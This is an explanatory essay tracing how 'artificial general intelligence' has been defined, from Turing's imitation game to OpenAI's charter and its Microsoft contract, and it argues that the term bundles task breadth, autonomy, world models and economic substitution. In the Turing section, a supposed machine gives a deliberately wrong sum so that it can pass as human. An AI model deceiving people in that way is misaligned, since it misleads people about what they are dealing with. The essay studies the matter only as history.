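# Artificial General Intelligence as a Bundle of Separate Properties: Task Breadth, Autonomy, World Models and Economic Substitution

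## Where the term artificial general intelligence came from

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means an AI system whose abilities are about as broad as a person's, in contrast to software that does one job. Revell's *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang declares 'AGI has arrived'* (2026) reports that Huang, chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, made the declaration in September 2026. He was talking about GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI had released a few days before. The Free Press Journal's *'AGI Has Arrived'* reports that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, spoke of the start of an "AGI era", and that AI researchers looking at the same system disagreed.

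They could disagree so easily because the term has no settled meaning. People use it for at least four properties. Task breadth is the range of tasks that a system does well. Autonomy is how much of a task it can carry out without human direction. A world model is an internal representation of how an environment works, which lets a system predict the results of actions, including ones it has not tried. Economic substitution is the replacement of paid human work by AI. The earliest known definition, from a 1997 paper about nanotechnology and war, already combined some of these properties.

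### Models, agents and benchmarks

GPT-6 Astra is a model, a program whose behaviour comes mostly from training on large amounts of data rather than from rules written by a programmer, as in older software. A model becomes an agent when it has a goal and a way to act on things. An agent takes a step, checks what happened and picks the next step, for example to book a flight through an airline's website. The harness is the software around the model that supplies its instructions, tools and memory, such as a program that lets it run code and save notes for later.

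Harnesses make it hard to say how capable "the model" is. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind paper, compares the difficulty to concluding that a person becomes more intelligent by picking up a calculator. The paper still favors testing the whole system, including its tools, because companies often don't disclose how their systems work and a score for the model alone would be a poor guide to how the product performs in use.

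A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a rule for scoring them. In ARC-AGI-3, for example, a system enters an unfamiliar environment and has to guess the rules and the goal, then plan how to reach that goal. Astra scored 99.9% on it, according to ASCII.jp's *「AGIは到来した」NVIDIAジェンスン・フアンCEOが断言 一方で異論も* (2026), a Japanese news report on NVIDIA CEO Jensen Huang's claim that AGI has arrived.

Interpreting such a score requires a human baseline, which is how well people do on the same tasks under the same conditions. The comparison depends heavily on which people are chosen. Burnell and colleagues propose a representative sample of adults with at least an upper secondary education. *Levels of AGI for Operationalizing Progress on the Path to AGI*, an earlier DeepMind paper by Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues (2023), uses only adults who already have the skill in question, so a system's English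 writing is compared with that of literate, fluent English speakers. The same system could easily beat the average person in the first group but not in the second, more skilled group.

### From thinking machines to narrow AI

The ambition to build a generally intelligent machine is older than the term "artificial general intelligence". In *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, Turing (1950) replaced the question "Can machines think?" with a game, because he thought that settling it from the ordinary meaning of the words would amount to an opinion poll. In the game, an interrogator exchanges typed messages with a man and a woman, known to him only as X and Y, and has to work out which is which. The man tries to mislead him, while the woman tries to help. Turing then asked whether the interrogator would be wrong as often if a machine took the man's part.

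Because the conversation is typed, the interrogator can't judge the machine by its looks or voice but can ask about nearly any subject. Turing's sample questions include a request for a sonnet on the Forth Bridge, a chess position, and the sum of 34957 and 70764. The imagined player takes about half a minute to add the numbers and gives an answer that is out by 100, presumably on purpose, since being too good at arithmetic could reveal a machine. Turing expected that in about fifty years a computer would play so well that an average interrogator would have at most a 70% chance of identifying it correctly after five minutes. He thought the original question, whether machines can think, was "too meaningless to deserve discussion", but he also predicted that by the end of the century educated people would talk of machines thinking without expecting anyone to object.

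Turing granted that a machine might do something that deserved to count as thinking and still not sound like a person. In his view, passing the imitation game would therefore be enough, but failing it would prove little. Morris and colleagues doubt that passing proves much either, because modern language models can pass some versions of the test and, in practice, it often reveals how easy people are to fool. But like Turing, they judge a machine by what it can do and leave aside whether it thinks.

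In 1955 John McCarthy, Marvin Minsky, Nathaniel Rochester and Claude Shannon proposed a two-month summer study at Dartmouth College. Their proposal contains the first published use of "artificial intelligence". The compiled timeline *Evolving definitions of powerful AI* reproduces their aims, which were broad from the start. They wanted machines to use language, form concepts, solve problems "now reserved for humans" and improve themselves.

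Attempts to build general intelligence made little progress. Pennachin and Goertzel describe several in *Contemporary Approaches to Artificial General Intelligence*. The General Problem Solver broke a goal into smaller and smaller subgoals until simple rules could achieve each one. It solved the Towers of Hanoi and puzzles in which letters stand for digits, but it learned nothing from solving them. In Cyc, a project that began in the mid-1980s, trained staff encoded common sense as logical formulas. The project produced a useful database but no independent intelligence. Japan's Fifth Generation project tried to put all the pieces together and failed, in Pennachin and Goertzel's opinion because its engineering wasn't based on a theory of mind. Over the 1970s and 1980s, most of the field turned to solutions designed for particular domains, according to Temple University's online guide *Artificial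 General Intelligence*.

Pennachin and Goertzel use the term "narrow AI" for programs that show intelligence in one specialised area, such as chess or medical diagnosis. Deep Blue, IBM's chess computer, is the standard example. General AI covers a wide range of tasks, and in that sense ChatGPT is an example. A general system can still be less skilled than a narrow one. In 2023 Morris and colleagues rated Deep Blue at or above the 99th percentile of skilled adults at chess, but put ChatGPT on their lowest level of general AI, roughly equal to an unskilled person on most tasks.

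### A military definition, 1997

The earliest reported use of "artificial general intelligence" is in *Nanotechnology and International Security* (Gubrud, 1997), a paper by Mark Gubrud, then at the University of Maryland. Gubrud worried about an arms race in which a country whose factories could copy themselves, or run without people, might build up its forces faster than its rivals could respond, ending the nuclear stalemate. Gubrud thought that people, not materials or technology, limited the scale of arms production and military operations, because people get tired, make mistakes, go home at night and resist "being herded into senseless wars". AI that could serve as a general replacement for the human brain would remove that limit.

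His definition has three parts: the systems "rival or surpass the human brain in complexity and speed", can "acquire, manipulate and reason with general knowledge", and are usable in "essentially any phase of industrial or military operations" that would otherwise need a human intelligence. He added that they need not be conscious or have any ability irrelevant to the job. He cared about whether they could replace human brains in work such as running a mine or factory, flying an aircraft, analysing intelligence data or planning a battle.

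Gubrud's definition already bundles separate properties. One clause describes the machinery, another what the system can do with knowledge, and a third where an employer or an army could use it. These properties need not occur together, and Gubrud partly acknowledges this when he predicts, a few lines later, that real AI systems will only roughly resemble people and will bypass "human equivalence" altogether. Morris and colleagues object specifically to the comparison with the brain. Today's language models work well without learning the way humans do, so resemblance to a brain seems unnecessary.

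### A title for a book

AI researchers did not notice Gubrud's paper, and the term was later coined a second time. Goertzel recounts in *Who coined the term “AGI”?* that he and Cassio Pennachin were editing a collection on approaches to powerful, broadly capable AI, and their working title, "Real AI", seemed too controversial. He emailed friends for suggestions, and Shane Legg, a researcher who had once worked for him, suggested "Artificial General Intelligence". Goertzel did not love it but liked the alternatives less. He dates this to "2002 or so", while Burnell and colleagues, who include Legg, give 2001.

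"Strong AI" was the obvious rival, and Goertzel had two objections to it. Its opposite is "weak AI", a rude thing to call Deep Blue. It also had a meaning in philosophy already, where John Searle had used it for the claim that a suitably programmed computer really is a mind. "General" had the advantage of recalling the general factor in intelligence testing, the single quantity that IQ tests are supposed to measure. But Goertzel was frank about the weaknesses of his new label. No real system will ever be totally general, he wrote, and nobody has a totally clear idea of what intelligence means. (Legg later co-wrote a paper that collected more than 70 definitions of it.)

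In *Artificial general intelligence*, Goertzel and Pennachin (2007) say they "christen" a previously unnamed body of work that aimed to engineer general intelligence in the short term. They complain in the opening chapter that research on general intelligence had acquired "a bit of a bad reputation", as though it were like building a perpetual motion machine. The name was also polemical, since it set this work apart from the rest of AI and claimed the field's original goal for it.

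Pennachin and Goertzel's account of AGI differs a good deal from Gubrud's. They describe a program that can solve "a variety of complex problems in a variety of different domains" and that "controls itself autonomously", with thoughts, worries and feelings of its own. Their account does not involve factories, armies or jobs. Burnell and colleagues quote another wording from the book, which requires "a reasonable degree of self-understanding and autonomous self-control" and the ability to learn to solve problems that the system did not know about when it was created. Pennachin and Goertzel also list the ability to get better at new types of problem with experience, and they say flatly that a system incapable of learning cannot achieve intelligence.

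### The stated goal of large companies

In the 2000s, AGI was a term used by a small group of researchers who felt that their field had gone in the wrong direction. It reached industry partly through Legg, who went on to co-found DeepMind, according to IBM's account of the term, and who co-authored both DeepMind papers on measuring AGI. It also reached industry through OpenAI, which already described its purpose as building safe AGI on an early web page, *Mission*, from when it was a non-profit with 60 researchers and engineers.

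OpenAI's charter later defined AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work", as The Next Web reported in *The AI company Elon Musk co-founded intends to create machines* (2018). This definition drops the earlier references to self-understanding, worries and feelings, and refers to work instead. Whatever its merits as a definition of intelligence, it suits an organisation seeking funds, because investors can put a price on work.

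OpenAI also promised that if another project that shared its values and cared about safety came close to building AGI first, OpenAI would stop competing with that project and start helping it. The charter gives a better-than-even chance of success within two years as a typical trigger. Applying that condition requires people to agree, at least roughly, on what counts as success.

In *The OpenAI Mission*, Brockman and Sutskever announced a new legal structure, OpenAI LP, intended in particular to raise more capital for building AGI. OpenAI designed the company to put the AGI mission ahead of returns to investors, so a term that had started as a book title now governed, on paper, what the company owed them.

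OpenAI's wording continued to change. Brockman and Sutskever repeat the charter's definition but replace "highly autonomous systems" with "automated systems", which is a looser condition (a bottling plant is automated but not autonomous). OpenAI's *Our vision for the future of AGI* doesn't mention work and refers instead to AI systems that are "generally smarter than humans". Altman (2026), in *Our principles*, keeps AGI as the company's mission but uses the term only twice and does not define it. Desmarais points out in *OpenAI just changed its principles. Here’s what’s changing* (2026) that the new principles omit the promise to step aside.

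### The wordings side by side

The table sets Turing's test beside the three definitions and marks which of the four properties each contains.

| Wording | Task breadth | Autonomy | World model | Economic substitution | Other conditions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Turing, 1950 | Yes: almost any subject open to typed questions | No | No | No | Passing for a human |
| Gubrud, 1997 | Yes: general knowledge, nearly any operation | Implied | Not named; reasoning with general knowledge comes closest | Yes: usable wherever a human intelligence would be needed | Brain-like complexity and speed |
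| Goertzel and Pennachin, 2007 | Yes: many problems in many domains | Yes: "autonomous self-control" | Not named; learning to solve unforeseen problems comes closest | No | Self-understanding |
| OpenAI, 2018 | Yes, within paid work: "most economically valuable work" | Yes: "highly autonomous" | No | Yes, as the ability to do the work better than people | None |

Task breadth is the only property that appears in every row, and no row names a world model. Arguably, a system would struggle to reason with general knowledge, or to handle problems its makers never foresaw, without some internal picture of how things work. But that is a theory about how the ability arises, and it needs its own evidence.

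Autonomy is in most of the rows, but its meaning varies. Goertzel and Pennachin use it to describe a mind that runs itself. OpenAI's charter uses it alongside paid work, where it most naturally means working without a supervisor. Gubrud does not use the word in his definition, but he later imagines a war machine that runs itself and that commanders can order into action "without delay or resistance". Such a machine would have a great deal of autonomy in how it carried out its orders, but it would not choose them.

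Although Goertzel and Legg put the term into circulation, the definition in OpenAI's charter is closer to Gubrud's than to the one in the book. Gubrud and OpenAI both describe a machine that can do a person's job.

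## Why no definition of AGI has held

GPT-6 Astra got a near-perfect score on ARC Prize's ARC-AGI-3 test. *AGI 怎样才算真的来了？* (吴, 2026), a Chinese essay on what would count as AGI really arriving, quotes the ARC Prize team as saying that Astra is an important advance in generality but that they do not claim it is AGI. Brockman and Huang knew about the same score when they made their announcements.

Writers on the subject give four explanations for disagreements over how to define AGI: definitions leave too much unspecified; each kind of definition either tests for the wrong thing or gives a result too late; the term involves a value judgement, which evidence alone can't settle; and companies have had a financial stake in the answer. All four could be true, but they imply different remedies, so one way to test an explanation is to see whether its remedy works.

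### What "better than humans" leaves open

In *Definitional alignment before capability alignment*, Aguilera Briones (2026) points out that definitions of AGI such as "a system that is better than humans at most cognitive tasks" leave parameters unstated, including which humans, which tasks, and under what conditions of access and effort. Anyone who applies the definition has to choose these parameters, and whether Astra qualifies as AGI depends on those choices.

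The choice of tasks makes the most visible difference. According to 吴, Astra scored 97.6% on FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of very hard mathematics problems, and 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0, which tests how well a system operates a computer. On Agents' Last Exam, made up of complex professional tasks, it scored 59.3%, and on AutomationBench, which is closer to ordinary office processes, 41.4%. An examiner who picks mathematics will pass Astra, and one who picks office work may well not. (I.e. probably not: 41.4% means little until someone gives people the same tasks, and they might do worse.)

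Definitions that compare AI with humans also depend on which humans are meant. Few adults could solve even one of the FrontierMath problems, so Astra easily beats the median adult at mathematics. It is presumably much closer in ability to the specialists who work on such problems. Aguilera Briones lists four groups that people use without always saying which they mean: the median adult, the well-educated adult, the expert in the field and the whole human population. The last is a far harder standard than the others, since no single person meets it.

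The help a model gets during a test matters just as much. Astra scored 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3 with a harness that OpenAI had built for it, which preserved the model's hidden reasoning between requests and compressed its earlier exploration so it could continue from there. In ARC Prize's standard harness, it scored 62.7%. 吴 treats the lower score as closer to a measure of the model alone and the higher one as a measure of a whole optimised system, but doesn't call the custom harness cheating, because AI systems in real use also have memory and tools. With a pass mark of 90%, Astra passes only with OpenAI's harness.

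Some people conclude from gaps like this that the raw intelligence for AGI already exists and only the harness is missing. Todd disagrees in *Do we already have AGI?*, because some of the gaps look to him like gaps in raw skill. He argues that even if they weren't, building the right harness is a large part of the work, so there is no AGI until someone has built it.

A definition may also require that a system can already do a task, or only that it can learn to. ARC-AGI-3 tests whether a system can work out unfamiliar rules within a session, which Astra does very well, but the score doesn't measure whether it would get better at a job over a year, as employers expect of a new hire. Some definitions require the machine to be cheaper than a person as well as better, and Astra's percentage scores don't account for cost. Even if Astra did an analyst's work perfectly, it would not meet such a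 definition if its computing cost more than the analyst's salary.

Small changes in wording can greatly change a forecast. Aguilera Briones cites an expert survey that asked when unaided machines would do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, and when all human labour would be fully automatable. The questions sound nearly the same, but the median answer was 2047 to the first and 2116 to the second. Although the forecasts predate Astra and are probably out of date, the 69-year gap between them is a reason not to treat one phrase as a paraphrase of the other.

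Six months before his September declaration, Huang had said that AGI existed under a definition that let him count a short-lived company. The Hans India's *Jensen Huang Says AGI Has Arrived* describes a podcast on which the host, Lex Fridman, proposed that AGI means an AI able to create and run a billion-dollar technology company. Huang said that we already had it. "You said a billion, and you didn't say forever," he explained, since an AI agent might well create an app that billions of people paid 50 cents for and dropped after a couple of months. But he put the odds of 100,000 such agents building Nvidia at "zero percent".

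These blanks are as old as the term, but they have become a nuisance only recently. Helen Toner, who sat on OpenAI's board in 2023, has a good explanation. AI is jagged, far above people at some tasks and below them at others that look similar, so it may meet one definition years before it meets another. If AI had progressed smoothly from the level of a mouse to that of a chimpanzee and then a person, a single system would have met all the definitions at roughly the same time, and nobody would have needed to choose among them.

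Unstated parameters explain why a loose definition of AGI gives no clear verdict, but not why careful people fill in those parameters so differently. Morris and colleagues graded performance against percentiles of skilled adults. In 2025, 33 researchers proposed matching a well-educated adult across ten areas of cognitive ability. François Chollet, who created the ARC-AGI tests, defines intelligence by how efficiently a system picks up skills it was not prepared for. These definitions are all much more careful than "better than humans at most cognitive tasks", but they still disagree. In Aguilera Briones's view, they measure three different quantities, rather than giving three estimates of the same one.

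### Behaviour, internals and impact

In *AGI is not a milestone*, Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) sort definitions of AGI by whether they concern a system's behaviour in controlled settings, its internals, or its impact on the world. They argue that each kind has a fatal flaw.

Definitions of AGI most often rely on behaviour, which in practice means benchmarks. For example, the forecasting site Metaculus has a question about "human-machine intelligence parity" that depends on exam questions in mathematics, physics and computer science. But developers can tailor a system to the exam, and it may pass without being much use in the real world.

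Definitions based on internal workings require a system to truly understand cause and effect, and to reason, plan and learn as people do. Researchers can't easily observe any of that, so they test behaviour instead, and sooner or later somebody builds a machine that passes without the internal workings the test was meant to detect. Narayanan and Kapoor add that systems with uneven abilities will probably transform society long before they resemble people in every respect, so anyone waiting for this kind of AGI would notice the change late.

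The two authors care about AI's impact, and they would find OpenAI's charter definition very useful if anybody could apply it. But whether AI outperforms people at most paid work, as the definition requires, depends on laws, employers and customers as well as on the system, so no laboratory can test for it, and we can find out only after AI has spread through the economy.

Many definitions mix the three. Gubrud's, with its separate clauses on machinery, knowledge and use, has something of each.

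Narayanan and Kapoor think AGI has so many definitions because people care about the effects they expect it to have on the world, while a definition has to pick out a system, and a system's properties are only loosely connected to its effects. Critics will therefore complain, rightly, that any given definition leaves out either what is testable or what matters.

They go further and argue that AGI isn't a milestone. They compare it with the Manhattan Project, where a working bomb was a sensible milestone because nobody could doubt an explosion and the weapon immediately affected the war and world politics. They argue that AGI will have neither feature. No particular level of ability has special significance, and the economic effects will take decades, as they did with electricity and computing, because businesses have to develop products, train staff and reorganise. A business or government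 therefore has no reason to change what it does immediately after a company announces that it has built AGI.

On safety, they separate capability, which is how well a system solves the tasks it gets, from power, which is how much it can change its surroundings. They think Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, mixes the two in his description of "powerful AI", a term he uses to avoid "AGI". He starts with abilities such as proving unsolved theorems and writing excellent novels, then moves on to ordering materials, directing experiments and giving people instructions, which depend partly on whether people let the AI do them.

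Narayanan and Kapoor make a stronger case about definitions than about consequences. Their claim that a declaration of AGI changes nothing depends on a forecast of slow adoption and on confidence that people will keep control of what AI is allowed to do. Those who expect AI to speed up AI research sharply will accept neither. Narayanan and Kapoor concede that they could be wrong about runaway self-improvement and want early warning systems for it. Even then, the event to watch for would be self-improvement rather than AGI, and it might come before AGI or long after it, depending on how AGI is defined.

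A benchmark closer to real office work, such as AutomationBench, narrows the gap between behaviour and impact somewhat, but can't close it, because a test doesn't involve customers or regulators. An announcement of AGI would have mattered immediately to at least one business, Microsoft, because of its contract with OpenAI.

### A word that also passes judgement

In the 1950s the philosopher W. B. Gallie described "essentially contested concepts", of which art is a typical example. Calling something a work of art partly describes it and partly praises it, so people who know the language well and agree on every fact about the object can still disagree endlessly about whether the word applies.

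Aguilera Briones finds that AGI at least partly fits Gallie's idea of an essentially contested concept. Calling something "intelligent" praises it. Intelligence has many components, which people rank differently, and new cases change how they use the word. The rival camps know that the term is disputed and use this to their advantage. Gallie also required a shared exemplar, a case that all sides accept as the real thing, and Aguilera Briones leaves open whether AGI has one. A human being is the obvious candidate, but the camps disagree about which human traits count. In *Unsocial Intelligence*, Blili-Hamelin, Hancox-Li and Smart reach a compatible view by classifying the definitions of AGI, which they judge to contain conflicting values and assumptions.

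In 2023, for example, a research team reported "sparks" of AGI in an early frontier model. Other researchers largely accepted the description of what the model had done but disagreed over whether it counted as general intelligence.

Aguilera Briones built a procedure for such quarrels, called DAF-AGI (Definitional Alignment Framework for AGI). It takes a definition and grades it high, partial or low on five questions:

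- Could competent people on both sides agree on the result of a test?
- Does the definition require breadth, either across domains fixed in advance or through transfer to situations the system was not prepared for?
- Does it say whether the system must act autonomously? (A clear no scores as well as a clear yes. Only silence scores low.)
- Does it say precisely which standard, or which people, the system has to match?
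- Does the rule keep the same meaning over time, so that nobody can change the threshold once the results are in?

There is no total score. A sixth step, an audit, records who wrote the definition, who gains from the verdict, who certifies it, whether outsiders can check or appeal it, and who may revise it.

Aguilera Briones then evaluates the claim that current systems are already AGI because they outperform a well-educated adult on many cognitive tasks, using five families of definition and a sixth position that rejects attempts to define AGI. "Current" means the systems covered by sources from 2024 and 2025. The table gives the grades in the order of the questions above (H for high, P for partial, L for low).

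| Family | What it counts | Grades | Verdict on the claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Performance superiority | Tasks done as well as or better than people | P, L, L, L, L | Can be yes, if one accepts the chosen tasks as broad enough |
| Economic substitution (OpenAI's charter) | Paid work | P, P, P, P, P | Undecided without evidence that AI is replacing workers broadly |
| Capability levels (Morris and colleagues) | Position on a grid of performance and breadth | P, H, H, P, P | No: "Emerging", the lowest level of general AI |
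| Psychometric parity (the 33 researchers) | A full profile of cognitive abilities | H, H, P, H, P | No: serious deficits, above all in long-term memory |
| Skill acquisition (Chollet) | Efficiency at learning new tasks | H, H, P, H, P | No: the best 2025 competition entry solved 24% of a private set of puzzles that people find easy |
| Rejection of any single definition | Nothing | L, the rest undefined | Declines to answer |

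Two of the families can use the phrase "well-educated adult" differently. A performance definition can require a system to beat such a person at many tasks, while the psychometric definition requires it to match the person across the full range of abilities, including memory. The claim combines the demanding-sounding standard of the psychometric definition with the easy test of a performance definition, without specifying which is meant.

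A defender of the claim could reasonably ask why a system that already does most of what educated adults are paid to do should also need their kind of long-term memory, or have to solve contrived puzzles. Aguilera Briones accepts this as a legitimate argument about which definition of AGI should be used, but says its supporters should make that argument openly instead of presenting it as a finding about the system.

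The study has considerable limits, most of which its author states. One person chose the definitions, wrote the criteria, did the grading and composed the claim, which no particular advocate is on record as making. The definition in the performance family is also a composite written for the study. Nobody has checked whether another person would give the same grades. The grades also assume that a definition is meant to settle public disputes. Somebody who wanted an early warning of danger would accept more false alarms and might grade differently. Sorting the definitions by what they count also produces some of the divergence between them.

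Under Chollet's family of definitions, the answer was no because of a score of 24% on ARC-AGI-2, but Astra's newer results on ARC-AGI-3 at least reopen that question. New evidence can therefore change the answer within a family of definitions, but it can't establish which family to use.

Gallie's account, which attributes the argument to differing values, predicts that it will continue as evidence accumulates. So far it has, but hidden parameters would also explain this. The two explanations predict different outcomes only once everyone has said exactly what they mean. If unstated terms were the problem, the argument should then stop. In the exchange about memory and puzzles, it continues because the two sides still disagree about which abilities deserve the name. This gives Gallie's account some support, but Aguilera Briones imagined the exchange, and real disputants might be more accommodating.

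### The contract between OpenAI and Microsoft

Microsoft first invested in OpenAI in 2019, putting in $1 billion. OpenAI insisted that it regain exclusive rights to its technology once it achieved AGI, as Reuters' *OpenAI’s AGI chase is a tricky mix of concept and contract* recounts. The contract later became public as an exhibit in Elon Musk's court case against Altman. It defined AGI in nearly the same words as OpenAI's charter, according to techyes' *Microsoft and OpenAI’s definition of AGI was just revealed* (2026).

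That wording leaves the usual points undefined, and OpenAI's board was responsible for settling them. VentureBeat reported in 2023 that the non-profit's six directors, including Toner, would decide when the company had attained AGI, and that Microsoft's licences would not cover any system that qualified. Two legal experts told VentureBeat that it was unusual for a board to decide this, though one of them, Anthony Casey of the University of Chicago, saw no legal obstacle.

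OpenAI and Microsoft also reportedly agreed on a profit threshold for AGI. Willison (2026), in *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause*, quotes a report by The Information on an undisclosed 2023 agreement that OpenAI would reach AGI only when its systems could generate the maximum total profits due to its earliest investors, about $100 billion. The Decoder's *The true definition of AGI is maximum returns* presents the figure as an addition to the definition about work, and notes that OpenAI was losing money and did not expect an annual profit until 2029.

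A profit threshold is easier to check than "most economically valuable work", although lawyers could still dispute what "able to generate" means. But it is a very poor measure of intelligence. A fairly dull system with enough paying customers could reach $100 billion even if a brilliant one with strong competitors never did.

Reuters compares the clause to early catastrophe bonds, whose buyers are paid to take on the risk of hurricanes and other disasters. Vague terms led to disputes, including a five-year legal fight over what a bond covered after a hurricane in 2008. The market has since moved toward triggers that anybody can observe, such as the wind speed at a particular place. No one knows what the equivalent measurement for AGI would be.

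By 2025 Microsoft was worried that OpenAI might declare AGI too early, according to Fortune (2025). That October, OpenAI (2025) and Microsoft announced that an independent panel of experts would have to verify any declaration. They did not name the panel's members or say what test it would use. They also made Microsoft's rights depend less on a declaration. Microsoft would keep its rights to models and products through 2032, including models built after AGI. Its rights to OpenAI's confidential research methods would last until the panel verified AGI or until 2030, whichever came first.

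A good deal of money still depended on the panel. OpenAI would share its revenue with Microsoft, about 20% of it according to Reuters, until the panel verified AGI, so OpenAI stood to gain at Microsoft's expense if the panel said yes.

On 27 February 2026, OpenAI (2026) and Microsoft said jointly that the contractual definition of AGI and the process for deciding whether OpenAI had reached it were unchanged. Two months later they amended the agreement, and OpenAI (2026) announced the new terms in a statement that doesn't mention AGI. Under these terms, the payments will continue through 2030 "independent of OpenAI's technology progress", up to a total cap, and Microsoft's licence through 2032 is no longer exclusive. Microsoft (2026) published the same terms.

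Willison concludes from the phrase about technology progress that the clause no longer applies, and notes that The Verge reached the same conclusion. Aguilera Briones is more cautious, because the public documents don't include the companies' reasons or specify whether the panel still has any function. The documents do show that calendar dates now govern terms that used to depend on AGI.

Reuters cites a report by The Information that part of Amazon's recent investment in OpenAI could depend on whether OpenAI goes public or achieves AGI. GeekWire found that the filings include a "Mandatory Funding Event" that would oblige Amazon to buy its remaining shares within five business days, but they redact the definition, so outsiders can't tell whether it involves AGI. Altman has told CNBC that OpenAI isn't making new deals that end when AGI arrives.

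In 2025, some of the leaders most associated with AGI distanced themselves from it. Asked in August whether GPT-5 brought the world closer to AGI, Altman called AGI "not a super useful term", Newsio (2025) reports. He objected that companies and individuals define it differently, and that a definition based on doing much of the world's work is difficult because that work keeps changing. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, dismissed declarations of AGI as "senseless benchmark hacking" and proposed 10% economic growth as the real benchmark, according to Reuters.

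OpenAI's leaders changed their position on AGI three times in little more than a year. Altman, who had earlier dismissed the term, said on a podcast late in 2025 that "we built AGI" and that people had hardly noticed. By 吴's account, shortly before Astra's release Altman was again calling the term extremely vague and came close to dismissing it as an irrelevant marketing term. Brockman then announced the AGI era.

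Money explains only part of the confusion. Financial interests help to explain who says what and when, and why Microsoft wanted somebody other than OpenAI to judge. But the term was vague before the money arrived, as Goertzel's doubts about his own label show, and researchers with no stake in the Microsoft contract also disagree about the definition. An independent panel can remove a conflict of interest, but its members would still have had to decide what "most economically valuable work" means.

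### Clear from afar, vague close up

In June 2026 the AI safety researcher Geoffrey Irving defended the term AGI against its critics, arguing that a word can be clear from a distance and vague up close without being incoherent. Many ordinary words are like this. Passengers on a plane can all point to the city below, for example, though nobody on the ground could say exactly where it begins.

Toner starts from a similar picture but reaches the opposite conclusion. She describes AGI as a "fuzzy cloud" of related ideas. In the early 2000s, when AI meant programs that read postcodes or filtered spam, the vague term was good enough because all of those ideas were far from existing systems and in the same direction. Today's best systems meet some people's definitions and fall well short of others', so one listener takes "AGI" to mean a current model with tools, another an AI that could run civilisation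 without people, and a third a conscious machine that works like a brain. She would rather people named the specific change they expect, such as fully automated AI research or an AI that no longer needs humans to supply its energy and chips. As a general term she suggests "superintelligence", which is just as vague but still refers to something far enough beyond current systems to indicate a direction.

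Irving and Toner can both be right, since a concept can be meaningful but no longer very useful. Irving's reply works well against the complaint about hidden parameters, because "tall" is meaningful even when no height or comparison group is given. It is a weaker answer to Narayanan and Kapoor's complaint that AGI gives nobody a reason to act. It would not have helped the expert panel, which needed an answer at the distance where he grants that the term is vague.

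It also answers only part of the argument about values. Vagueness is uncertainty about how much of something is enough, but definitions of AGI also differ in what they measure. A system that did nearly all paid work but could never learn anything new would clearly be AGI under OpenAI's charter definition and clearly not under Chollet's.

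## The argument that AGI bundles four separate properties

If definitions of AGI measure different things, one response is to stop asking whether a system is AGI and ask about each of those things separately. This is the conclusion of the bundling argument:

1. People use "AGI" for task breadth, autonomy, world models and economic substitution.
2. Each of these properties can exist without the others.
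3. So evidence that a system has one of them supports the claim that it has another only if somebody shows a further link between the two.
4. So people should replace claims about AGI with claims about each property.

The first premise is about how people use the word, and it is weakest for world models, because neither Gubrud's definition nor OpenAI's mentions them. People tend to bring them up when explaining why a system is *not* AGI. *Retiring “AGI”*, an essay in favour of dropping the label, gives the lack of a grounded world model as one reason language models won't grow into human-like minds. Aguirre (2025), in *Keep the Future Human*, includes world models in a table of abilities in which general AI still fell short of human experts.

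Even if the properties can exist apart, one may still be good evidence of another. A person can be tall and light, but height is a decent guide to weight, which we know from measuring a great many people. On this argument, the four properties may be correlated too, but the correlation has to be measured. We seldom test for it in people, because an adult who can talk sensibly about law, cookery and football can almost certainly also do the shopping alone. Our expectation that machines will be similar comes from this experience with people, so whether the properties go together in AI systems is an empirical question.

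The final step is practical advice, and it requires the extra assumption that the confusion caused by the single word outweighs the effort it saves. Blili-Hamelin, Graziul and colleagues (2025) make that case in *Stop treating ‘AGI’ as the north-star goal of AI research*. They list an "illusion of consensus" among six traps that talk of AGI makes worse, and ask researchers to set more specific goals.

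### Cases that separate the properties

ChatGPT-3.5, the version of ChatGPT that many people used in early 2023, could translate, give advice and write code, but it only responded to typed requests and could not act online. In *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*, Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025) rate AI systems from 0 to 5 on several scales. They give ChatGPT-3.5 a 3 for generality and a 2 for autonomy, because it composes its answers without help. It also had this breadth before it had any economic effect, since it had not replaced any workers when it was released.

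Morris and colleagues thought that, although it could do many tasks, it was roughly level with an unskilled person on most of them and matched a typical skilled adult on only some, such as writing short essays and simple code.

A simple robot vacuum cleaner is autonomous but narrow. It cleans a floor with nobody steering it and can do nothing else. The simplest ones have no map of the room. *Defining AI Agents* (Lassiter and Bent, 2026) describes this kind of design as reactive, meaning that the agent has rules linking conditions to actions (if you hit something, turn) and no internal representation of its surroundings. Such an agent can cope only with situations its designers anticipated, but that may be enough for a living-room floor. The vacuum cleaner also hasn't replaced much paid work, since most people vacuum their own floors.

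A driverless taxi is more impressive but separates the properties less clearly, since it has three of the four and lacks only breadth. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel give Waymo's self-driving car a 4 for autonomy and a 2 for generality, because it handles the full range of driving tasks but nothing else. It also tracks and predicts the traffic around it, which requires a world model of a sort, and does work that taxi drivers are paid to do.

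MuZero, a program that DeepMind introduced in 2019, has a world model without breadth. It isn't programmed with the rules of a game. Instead, it plays the game and learns a model that predicts where a possible move would lead and how good the resulting position would be, which it uses to look several moves ahead. Aguirre lists MuZero as an example of *general-purpose* AI, a label that fits the learning method but not the individual players it produces. The method works for chess, Go and dozens of Atari games, but DeepMind trained a new network for each, and the network that plays Go can't play chess.

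The automatic telephone exchange had no intelligence, yet it replaced workers. In the early 1900s, connecting calls by hand was one of the most common jobs for American women. Automatic exchanges did this work mechanically. In the simplest design, electrical pulses from the caller's dial moved a switch step by step to the right line. Feigenbaum and Gross (2024), in *Answering the Call of Automation*, report that AT&T replaced operators with mechanical switching in more than half of the US telephone network between 1920 and 1940, and that most of the jobs disappeared. Young women who entered the labour market afterwards found other work, largely in offices and services. But Feigenbaum and Gross found that, a decade later, the existing operators were more likely to be in lower-paying occupations or no longer working.

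| System | Task breadth | Autonomy | World model | Economic substitution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT-3.5 | Yes, but shallow | Little | Disputed | None on the day of its release |
| Simple robot vacuum | No | Yes | No | Hardly any |
| Waymo's driverless taxi | No | Yes | Yes, of traffic | Yes, of drivers |
| MuZero | No | Yes, within a game | Yes, of one game | No |
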